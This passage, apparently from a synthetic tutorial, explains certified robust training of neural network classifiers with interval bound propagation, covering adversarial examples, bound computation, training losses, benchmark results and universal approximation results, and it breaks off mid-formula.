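# Certified robust training with interval bound propagation: how it works, why it can fail to converge, and when it provably succeeds

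## What is certified robust training?

Certified robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer can later prove, for a given input, that no small change to that input alters the prediction. Researchers developed it in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after an attacker has altered them slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the strongest methods still rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a box of possible inputs through a network, layer by layer, and returns guaranteed limits on the outputs.

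### Networks, logits and the box

A classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed number of classes. A feed-forward neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each result. In this field the activation is nearly always the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A neuron is on if $z$ is positive and off if $z$ is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights and biases, written together as $\theta$, to lower a loss $L$, which shrinks as the logit of the correct class rises above the others.

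The attacker's freedom needs an exact definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The usual choice is a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the most by which the attacker may change any single input coordinate. The allowed inputs then form a box around the original $x$:

$$B(x, \epsilon) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every coordinate } i\}.$$

Papers call this set an $\ell_\infty$ ball. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. A network is robust at $x$ if it predicts the correct class everywhere in the box. Equivalently, the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, is positive everywhere in the box.

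### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the goal the form that the field still uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation finds the point in the box with the highest loss, which is what an attacker looks for. The outer minimisation chooses weights that keep this worst loss low. If the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no allowed change to that example can fool the network.

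The inner maximum is hard to compute. A ReLU neuron whose input may be positive or negative within the box splits the problem into two cases, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues note in *Reluplex* (2017) that a network with $n$ ReLU neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. Each case is easy because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed on or off, but there are too many cases to try. They also argued that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

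Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the gaps in that proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their construction turns a logical formula with $n$ variables into such a network, whose inputs each range from 0 to 1 and so form a box. The output can reach $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and those values make the formula true. A fast way to maximise one output over one box would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether such formulas have a solution, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The hardness comes from the number of ReLU neurons rather than from depth, and Sälzer and Lange show that polynomial time suffices if that number stays below a fixed limit.

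Even approximate verification is hard. According to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the true one unless P = NP. But all these results concern the worst case over all networks. A particular network may be easy to verify, and certified training aims to produce such networks.

### Attacks from below, bounds from above

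Since trainers cannot compute the inner maximum at every step, they put something else in its place. Adversarial training uses the loss at a bad input that an attack has found. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD): start somewhere in the box, move every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull the result back into the box if it has left, and repeat. Certified training takes the opposite side. It computes a guaranteed lower limit on every difference between the correct logit and another one, and evaluates the loss as if the network had reached all those limits at once. The true worst-case loss lies between the two:

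$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}.$$

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how each side can mislead. Let the original input be $x = 0$ and the radius 1, so that the attacker may choose any $x$ from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

$$m(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) - c \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

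where $c$ is one of the network's weights. At $x = 0$ the second neuron is off and the margin is 2, so the original input gets the correct class. The margin increases with $x$ at that point. A gradient attack that starts there moves left, stops at the edge of the box, $x = -1$, and finds a margin of 1. It finds the same margin for every value of $c$.

With $c = 8$ this result is badly wrong, because at the other edge, $x = 1$, the margin is $1 + 2 - 4 = -1$ and the prediction flips. With $c = 4$ the margin at $x = 1$ is 1, and the network is robust on the whole box. But interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the lower bound on the margin is $1 + 0 - 0.5c$. When $c = 4$ this bound is −1, and a negative bound cannot certify that the network is robust.

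| Weight $c$ | Margin the attack finds | True smallest margin | Interval lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | −1 | −3 | Not robust, but the attack fails |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Robust, but the bound is too loose to certify it |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Robust and certified |

The bound is loose because it pairs the first neuron's value at $x = -1$ with the second neuron's value at $x = 1$, although no single input produces both. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that for real networks, an attack always yields a concrete perturbed input, while interval bounds generally don't correspond to any input. The last two rows of the table suggest why training on a loose bound can still work. Lowering $c$ from 4 to 1 doesn't change the smallest margin, but it allows the bound to certify a network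 that was already robust. Training to minimise $L_{\text{bound}}$ pushes the weight in this direction.

In the toy network, a few random restarts would let the attack succeed, because any start above $x = 1/2$ leads to the failure at $x = 1$. Mądry and colleagues relied on such restarts, running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conceded that this does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and such points exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts at radius 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a point in the same box that the network classified as a two.

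### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier is a procedure that tries to prove a network robust on a given box. It must never certify an input that is not robust. An incomplete verifier, such as interval arithmetic, may fail to certify an input because the input is not robust or because the verifier's bound is too loose, and its output is the same in both cases. A complete verifier rejects an input only if an adversarial example exists.

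Many complete verifiers work by branch and bound: they split the problem at a neuron that could be on or off and bound each part separately. In the toy network with $c = 4$, one split is enough. When the second neuron is off, the margin is $2 + x$, and when it is on, the margin is $4 - 3x$. Both have a minimum of 1 on their part of the box, so the input is robust. An image classifier may need an enormous number of splits, and Kaulen and colleagues report that hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Trainers therefore use faster, incomplete bounds at every step and usually save complete verification for the finished network.

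Both sorts of certificate are deterministic, meaning they hold with no probability of error. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the combined prediction, with high probability, against changes of limited Euclidean length. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

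### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Researchers judge a trained network by three figures on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy, which many papers call adversarial accuracy, is the share that remains correct under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a particular verifier proves the prediction correct on the whole box. The share of examples that are truly robust is usually unknown, but it has a fixed place in the order:

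$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{truly robust} \;\le\; \text{attacked} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Gowal and colleagues report error rates that illustrate this chain for an IBP-trained network on MNIST at radius 0.1. Converted to accuracies, they are 98.94% on clean images and 97.89% under PGD. A nearly complete verifier, based on mixed-integer programming with a time limit of ten minutes per image, certified 97.77% of the test images, while interval bounds alone certified 97.08%. The truly robust share therefore lies between 97.77% and 97.89%, a range of 12 images in a test set of 10,000. Certified accuracy on the same network differed by 0.69 percentage points between the two verifiers, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which verifier was used.

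A network can have high attacked accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared PGD-based adversarial training with IBP training on MNIST at the same radius in *CTBENCH*, their benchmark of certified training methods. The adversarially trained network reached 99.47% clean and 98.97% attacked accuracy. Their verifier, a branch-and-bound program named MN-BaB, certified none of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, and they put certified accuracy at about zero. The IBP-trained network reached 98.87% clean, 98.27% attacked and 98.26% certified accuracy.

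Ten images are a small sample, and a verifier timing out does not show that an image is vulnerable. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for some small networks defended by strong adversarial training. On larger networks, adversarial training lacks proof of robustness. The IBP-trained network gained that proof but lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy. MNIST is an easy case, and the loss of accuracy is far larger on harder image datasets.

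### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one trained network, one input and one box around that input. Certified accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that have such a certificate, and any new image has to be certified separately.

Even within the box, a certificate does not establish that the prediction is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that it only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, which has a certificate for every input but is useless. By the same reasoning, an image that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can have a certificate for that class. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids the problem because the tester knows the labels and counts only correct predictions, but the operator of a deployed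 system has no labels. If the attacker moved the image by no more than $\epsilon$, and the received image has a certificate of radius $\epsilon$, the operator can conclude that the original would have received the same prediction, right or wrong.

The guarantee covers only changes inside the box. A box of radius 0.1 contains every change whose Euclidean length is at most 0.1, but a change of 0.2 to a single pixel falls outside it, even if a person would never notice. Rotating or shifting an image usually changes many pixels by more than $\epsilon$, so the guarantee usually doesn't cover those changes either. It also doesn't address model theft or backdoors that an attacker plants through the training process. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who has access to them, since they show which regions are not worth searching.

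The dispute is about what users will infer from the proofs, not whether the proofs are valid. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection still improves security, but they expect people who hear of a guarantee to neglect their other defences.

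## How does interval bound propagation compute bounds and train on them?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the margin by computing lower and upper bounds for every neuron, from the first layer to the logits. It uses one rule for the affine part of a layer, which multiplies by the weights and adds the biases, and another for the activation function.

### The two rules

Describe the box of values that enter a layer by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, so that value number $j$ lies between $c_j - r_j$ and $c_j + r_j$. At the input, $c$ is the original image and every entry of $r$ equals $\epsilon$. Before its activation, a single neuron computes $w \cdot x + b$. Any $x$ in the box has the form $x_j = c_j + r_j s_j$ with $s_j$ between −1 and 1, which gives

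$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot c + b + \sum_j w_j r_j s_j.$$

Each term of the sum lies between $-|w_j| r_j$ and $|w_j| r_j$. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so a single point of the box maximises all the terms together, and another minimises them all. The neuron's value therefore ranges exactly from $w \cdot c + b - |w| \cdot r$ to $w \cdot c + b + |w| \cdot r$. For a whole layer with weight matrix $W$, the rule is

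$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. A convolution is also a multiplication by a matrix, one with many zeros and repeated entries, so the same rule covers it.

Activations are simpler to bound. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so an input between $l$ and $u$ gives an output between $\mathrm{ReLU}(l)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. The same holds for any other increasing function, such as the sigmoid. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the 2019 conference version of the work on IBP by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, uses a box's lower and upper limits for activations and its centre and radius for affine layers. For affine layers, the centre and radius form takes two matrix multiplications instead of four.

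The proof that the final limits are valid takes only a few lines. Pick any allowed input $x'$. It lies in the input box by definition. If the values that enter a layer lie in that layer's box, the values that leave it lie in the next box, because each rule covers every point of the box it starts from. Repeating this step for each layer places the logits of $x'$ inside the final box. Since $x'$ could be any allowed input, the final box contains the logits of all of them. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A program that rounds its numbers has to round the limits outwards for the guarantee to hold strictly.)

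*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) points out that IBP also works for input sets that aren't boxes, as long as they translate into an interval for every neuron after the first affine layer. For example, if the attacker may make any change of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, the radius of a first-layer neuron's interval is $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. Later layers follow the usual rules.

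### A small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i),$$
$$f_1 = 2h_1 - h_2 + 1, \quad f_2 = h_1.$$

The logit $f_1$ belongs to the correct class. Let the original input be $(2, 1)$ and the radius 1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers whole. On the original input the hidden neurons output 3 and 1, the logits are 6 and 3, and the margin is 3. The two rules give these intervals:

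| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| $z_1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| $h_1$ | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| $h_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| $f_1$ | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 to 11 |
| $f_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

The second hidden neuron is unstable, meaning its input bounds lie on both sides of zero, so it may be on or off within the box. ReLU cuts off the negative part of its interval, which moves the centre from 1 to 1.5.

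The worst-case logits combine the lowest value of the correct logit with the highest value of the other logit. Here they are 0 and 5, so the lower bound on the margin is −5 and IBP can't certify the input.

Yet the network is robust on this box. The margin is $f_1 - f_2 = h_1 - h_2 + 1$. Where the second neuron is on, this equals $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) + 1 = 2x_2 + 1$, which is at least 1. Where it is off, $x_2 \ge x_1$ and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which is at least 3. The true smallest margin is therefore 1, so the interval bound is 6 too low.

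### Where the looseness comes from

The simplest example of the dependency problem is the expression $x - x$. If $x$ lies between 1 and 3, the result is always 0. But interval subtraction treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could differ, so it computes a lower bound of $1 - 3 = -2$ and an upper bound of $3 - 1 = 2$.

A single affine layer doesn't have this problem, since the two weights on $x$ add up to zero before any interval enters the calculation. It appears when one layer copies a value and a later layer subtracts the copies. Suppose two affine layers have no activation between them, or only ReLUs that are active over the whole box. Together they equal one affine layer with weights $W_2 W_1$, so their exact output radius is $|W_2 W_1|\, r$. IBP instead computes $|W_2||W_1|\, r$. It takes absolute values before positive and negative contributions can cancel, so its radius is at least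 as large as the exact one, and the excess can accumulate from layer to layer.

In the small network, dependency causes errors in two places. The output bound of −5 uses $h_1 = 1$ to make $f_1$ small and $h_1 = 5$ to make $f_2$ large, although both logits depend on the same neuron. The hidden layer's box also allows $h_1 = 1$ together with $h_2 = 3$, but $h_1$ equals 1 only at the input $(1, 0)$ and $h_2$ equals 3 only at $(3, 0)$. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the box is loose because it includes every combination of values from those intervals, even those that no input produces.

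### Folding the last layer into the margin

The error at the output has a cheap remedy. The last layer is affine, and a difference between two logits is an affine function of the logits, so the two steps merge into one. Let $w_y$ and $w_j$ be the last-layer weights for the correct class $y$ and another class $j$, let $b_y$ and $b_j$ be their biases, and let $c$ and $r$ describe the box of the last hidden layer. The lower bound on the logit difference is then

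$$\underline{m}_j = (w_y - w_j) \cdot c + b_y - b_j - |w_y - w_j| \cdot r.$$

In the small network, the combined weights on the hidden neurons are $2 - 1 = 1$ and $-1 - 0 = -1$. With these weights, the bound rises from $-5$ to $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$, which is still too low to certify the input.

Gowal and colleagues call this step the elision of the last layer. Without it, the last term of the formula would be $(|w_y| + |w_j|) \cdot r$. If a hidden neuron's two weights have the same sign, folding therefore raises the bound by twice the smaller absolute weight times the neuron's radius $r_i$; otherwise it changes nothing. The first neuron in the example has weights 2 and 1 and radius 2, so it contributes $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$, which accounts for the whole rise from −5 to −1. The remaining gap of 2 comes from the hidden layer, where the ReLU between the affine steps prevents a similar merger.

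### From bounds to a training loss

The IBP loss is the upper bound $L_{\text{bound}}$ for cross-entropy, with limits from interval arithmetic. In the form that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use, it is

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

The bound is valid because cross-entropy falls as any logit difference rises, and no true difference is below its limit $\underline{m}_j$. If the IBP loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the sum is less than 1, so every $\underline{m}_j$ is positive and the prediction is certified. The converse holds only for two classes, since with more classes several small positive margins can give a loss above $\log 2$.

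For the small network, the loss is 0.05 at the original input and 0.31 at the worst point of the box. The IBP loss is 1.31 with the folded bound and would be 5.01 without folding.

In practice, Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum,

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on the unperturbed example. At $\epsilon = 0$ every interval shrinks to a point and the two losses coincide. They lower $\kappa$ from 1 and raise $\epsilon$ from 0 during training, because IBP training tends to fail if it starts at the full radius.

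Every operation in the bound is differentiable except at isolated kinks, so ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient of the IBP loss. For the small network with $\kappa = 0$, at a bound of −1, the loss falls at a rate of 0.731 per unit increase in the bound. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step therefore moves each parameter by 0.0731 times its slope, which is the rate at which the bound changes with that parameter.

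| Unit | Weights and bias before | Slopes of the bound | Weights and bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | 1, 1; 0 | 1, 0; 1 | 1.073, 1; 0.073 |
| Second hidden neuron | 1, −1; 0 | −3, 0; −1 | 0.781, −1; −0.073 |
| Correct logit | 2, −1; 1 | 1, 3; 1 | 2.073, −0.781; 1.073 |
| Other logit | 1, 0; 0 | −1, −3; −1 | 0.927, −0.219; −0.073 |

The slope of −3 in the second row shows how the radius affects training. Raising that weight by a small amount $\delta$ raises the centre of $z_2$ by $2\delta$ and its radius by $\delta$, so the upper limit on $h_2$ rises by $3\delta$ and the bound falls by $3\delta$. At the original input, the same change would lower the margin by only $2\delta$. The extra $\delta$ is a penalty on the size of the weight, and the clean loss has no such penalty.

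With the new parameters, the lower limit on $h_1$ is 1.146 and the upper limit on $h_2$ is 2.269. The weights of the margin on these two neurons are now 1.146 and −0.561, and its bias is 1.146. The new bound is

$$1.146 \times 1.146 - 0.561 \times 2.269 + 1.146 \approx 1.19,$$

so a single step has turned an input that IBP could not certify into a certified one. The IBP loss falls from 1.31 to 0.27. The true smallest margin rises as well, from 1 to 2.06, but the bound rises faster, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.88. The step therefore made the network more robust and also easier to bound.

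A real training step averages the gradients of many examples, which may pull the weights in different directions, so progress is rarely this fast. Gowal and colleagues still observed the same tightening when they trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in the plane. The interval box around one example's logits started very loose and tightened over 800 steps.

### What the bounds cost

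IBP sends two quantities through the network, the centre and the radius, so computing the bounds costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training set, called an epoch, for a small network on a single graphics processor:

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| Adversarial, with seven PGD steps | 8.5 seconds |
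| Linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues | 2 minutes |

IBP is faster than adversarial training because PGD has to run the network forwards and backwards for each of its steps. Although the method in the last row uses random projections to run faster, Gowal and colleagues couldn't scale it to the largest of their three networks, which has 230,000 hidden neurons.

Linear relaxations cost more because they preserve some of the dependencies that intervals lose. One widely used example is CROWN, which encloses each activation between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards through the network until the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs. In the small network, $h_1$ equals $z_1$ throughout the box, and only the unstable neuron needs enclosing. Between −1 and 3, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, so $h_2 \le \tfrac{3}{4}(z_2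 + 1)$. Substituting this into the margin of the original network, before the gradient step, gives

$$h_1 - h_2 + 1 \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{3}{4}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + 1 = \tfrac{1}{4} x_1 + \tfrac{7}{4} x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $(1, 0)$, where it equals 0.5. This bound is below the true minimum of 1, but it is positive, so it certifies the input, whereas the folded interval bound of −1 did not. It is tighter because most of $x_1$ cancels before the calculation replaces $x_1$ with its limits.

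The lines depend on limits for each neuron's input, and CROWN computes these limits by the same backward substitution, which requires a separate linear function for every hidden neuron. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that CROWN took more than 12 gigabytes of memory to verify one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, on a convolutional network with only four layers. Training processes whole batches of images at every step, so this memory use prevents modern hardware from running at full speed. The paper also proposes a relaxed version of CROWN whose time and memory grow only linearly with the size of the network.

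CROWN-IBP is a compromise between the two approaches. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it uses interval bounds, which take little compute, for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final output, then gradually moves to pure IBP bounds as $\epsilon$ grows. Loss fusion, a later technique, reduced the computation further by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each logit difference separately.

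Each IBP training step takes little compute, but a full run can take a lot. Gowal and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results by training for 3,200 epochs on 32 tensor processing units, Google's machine-learning chips. At radius 8/255, this reached 32.04% certified accuracy, compared with 28.30% for a run of 350 epochs with smaller batches. Part of IBP's early success may therefore come from the amount of training and tuning that its speed allowed, an advantage that Gowal and colleagues emphasise.

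### Origins and first results

Interval arithmetic is much older than deep learning, and Gowal and colleagues cite Teruo Sunaga's 1958 work on interval algebra. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, brought this kind of reasoning into training with a method now known as DiffAI. It uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Mirman and colleagues offered several such descriptions, which trade precision against speed, and used them to train large networks with certifiable robustness. The options included boxes and zonotopes, shapes that can track some of the dependencies between neurons.

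Gowal and colleagues, whom Kaulen and colleagues credit with introducing IBP-based training, make a narrower claim. They state that their bounds are equivalent to Mirman and colleagues' interval domain and to a "constant verifier" that Dvijotham and others described earlier in 2018. Their contribution was to show that the loosest available relaxation could outperform tighter ones. To make it work, they added last-layer folding, cross-entropy and a gradual increase of $\epsilon$.

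The last of these changes, the gradual increase, mattered most. On MNIST at radius 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues kept it while testing the other two changes on three network sizes. They compared cross-entropy with a softplus loss, which penalises each wrong class separately. The table gives the median certified accuracy under IBP bounds over ten training runs.

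| Network | Softplus | Softplus, folded | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.91% | 73.79% | 74.33% | 75.06% |
| Medium | 79.76% | 80.04% | 81.90% | 81.98% |
| Large | 81.68% | 81.97% | 83.61% | 83.67% |

Gowal and colleagues used folding to evaluate every network, including those trained without it, so the table shows how folding affects training rather than how much it tightens the final check. They call the improvement small but consistent, though with cross-entropy it is only 0.06 points for the large network. That is far less than the variation between runs, since the middle half of the unfolded runs spans 82.89% to 84.27%. Folding clearly helps the small network with the softplus loss, and cross-entropy helps at every size. The larger networks seem able to adapt their weights so that the unfolded bound is nearly as good.

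The table below compares the main results from the 2019 version with the best earlier results that Gowal and colleagues list for the same radius. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The results in the last column come from their mixed-integer programming verifier, run with its time limit.

| Dataset and radius | Best earlier certified accuracy | IBP: clean accuracy | IBP: certified by interval bounds | IBP: certified by mixed-integer programming |
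|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.33% | 98.94% | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 98.34% | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.89% | 70.16% | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.78% | 49.49% | 31.56% | 32.04% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 62.44% | 85.18% | 60.65% | 62.40% |

IBP set new records on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius. It matched the best earlier result on SVHN and fell short on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, 2/255. The last two columns are close in most rows, so interval bounds are often nearly enough to prove a trained network robust. The exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where the gap is almost 6 points.

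Some of the improvement over earlier work comes from differences in networks and verifiers rather than in training. When Gowal and colleagues retrained the method of Wong and colleagues, which held the earlier MNIST record at radius 0.1, and checked it with their own verifier, it reached 96.99% verified accuracy. This cuts IBP's lead from 1.44 points to 0.78. At larger radii, the retrained method remained far below IBP, reaching 73.08% on MNIST at 0.3 and 20.79% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 record of 21.78% excludes a result of 26.67% by Dvijotham and others, who had used a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255.

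Gowal and colleagues also found that IBP gave higher accuracy under PGD than their adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (34.77% against 24.05%). They cautioned that this holds only for the network sizes they tried. Under a weaker attack of 20 steps without restarts, Mądry and colleagues' best published network reached 47.04% accuracy, while the large IBP network reached 39.9%.

To test whether the method scales, Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, interval bounds certified 6.13% of the validation images, while a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 0.1%. The researchers knew of no earlier certified result on ImageNet for perturbations of this kind. But clean accuracy was only 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same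 network under standard training.

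## Does a network that interval bounds can certify always exist?

For a fixed radius and a finite training set, if any network is robust on all the training boxes, then some network is also certifiable on them with IBP. If no such network existed, no training method could reach the point where IBP certifies every training example. Gowal and colleagues' best network certified fewer than a third of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255, while ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the clean images correctly. In this setting, the existence result rules out one possible explanation for the gap, that interval arithmetic is too crude for any accurate network to have tight bounds. Other theorems show that no network meets certain stricter requirements.

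### One function, two networks

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Take the function that equals 1 for $x \le 0$, equals 0 for $x \ge 1$, and falls in a straight line between them. Both of these networks compute it:

$$A(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)).$$

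On the box from −1 to 2, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. In network $A$, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so IBP returns −1 to 2. In network $B$, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, the expression in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU cuts off the negative part, so IBP returns the exact range, 0 to 1. The dependency problem arises in network $A$ because it uses $x$ twice, while network $B$ uses it only once.

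Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, gave a similar pair of networks for this function and then proved that a good network always exists. Let $f$ be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose an error $\delta > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in the set,

$$[l + \delta,\; u - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^{\#}(B) \;\subseteq\; [l - \delta,\; u + \delta],$$

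where $l$ and $u$ are the smallest and largest values of $f$ on $B$, and $n^{\#}(B)$ is the interval that IBP computes. If the box shrinks to a single point, this becomes the classical universal approximation theorem, by which neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

For a training set with two classes, the sign of a single output can decide the class. The theorem then applies to a continuous $f$ that equals 1 on the boxes around all examples of one class and −1 on those of the other. Such a function exists if no two boxes from different classes share a point. With $\delta = 0.5$, the theorem gives a network whose IBP interval on each box stays between 0.5 and 1.5 or between −1.5 and −0.5, so IBP certifies every example. For more classes, the same argument works for one logit at a time. If two boxes from different classes share a point, no network can classify every point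 in both boxes correctly, regardless of the verifier.

Baader and colleagues conclude that if a trained network is accurate enough for its users and a complete verifier proves it robust on many inputs, then there is another network that is as accurate and that IBP can prove just as robust. If training fails to find that network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

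### How the construction works

The proof cuts $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$. Each slice is 0 where $f$ lies below its band, $\delta/2$ where $f$ lies above it, and $f$ minus the band's lower edge in between. The slices and the minimum of $f$ add up to $f$. A separate small network approximates each slice and clips its output to the range from 0 to $\delta/2$ with nested ReLUs like those in network $B$. The IBP bounds on that output also stay within this range, so no slice can contribute an error larger than its height.

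For a given box, the slices well below the range of $f$ have to return exactly their full height, and the slices well above it have to return exactly zero. The slices in the middle return the whole interval from 0 to $\delta/2$, which is correct because $f$ crosses those bands. Only the slices near the two ends of the range can be wrong. There are at most two at each end, so the error at each end is at most $2 \times \delta/2 = \delta$.

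Each slice network is a clipped sum of bumps, each of which equals 1 on a rectangle of a fine grid and drops to 0 before the next grid points. One bump per grid cell would be enough for ordinary approximation, but not for interval bounds. If the input box straddles two cells, each cell's bump is 0 somewhere in the box, so IBP gives the sum a lower bound of 0 even if $f$ is above the band throughout. Baader and colleagues therefore add bumps for larger rectangles, so that a single bump covers the whole input box whenever $f$ is far enough above the band on that box. The clipping removes the excess where bumps overlap.

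In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to almost every activation in common use, including the sigmoid, tanh and softplus. They require only that copies of the activation can be combined into an increasing function that levels off on both sides. For ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ is one such function, rising from 0 to 1. Compressing such a function horizontally makes it approximate a step, and steps can be combined into bumps. Their bump for $m$ inputs needs $4m + 2$ ReLUs, compared with $10m - 3$ in the earlier construction. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is 3,138 instead of 7,837.

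The saving per bump hardly matters because the number of bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On MNIST, a grid with ten steps per pixel has $10^{784}$ cells, and the construction may also use larger rectangles.

### A smaller network for a finite training set

The theorem covers every box in the input space, whereas training needs only the boxes around the training examples. A direct calculation, which comes from neither paper, gives a far smaller network for that purpose. Let the box of example $i$ run from $l_{ik}$ to $u_{ik}$ in coordinate $k$, and give the example its own bump:

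$$\varphi_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - K \sum_k \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(l_{ik} - x_k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_k - u_{ik})\big]\Big).$$

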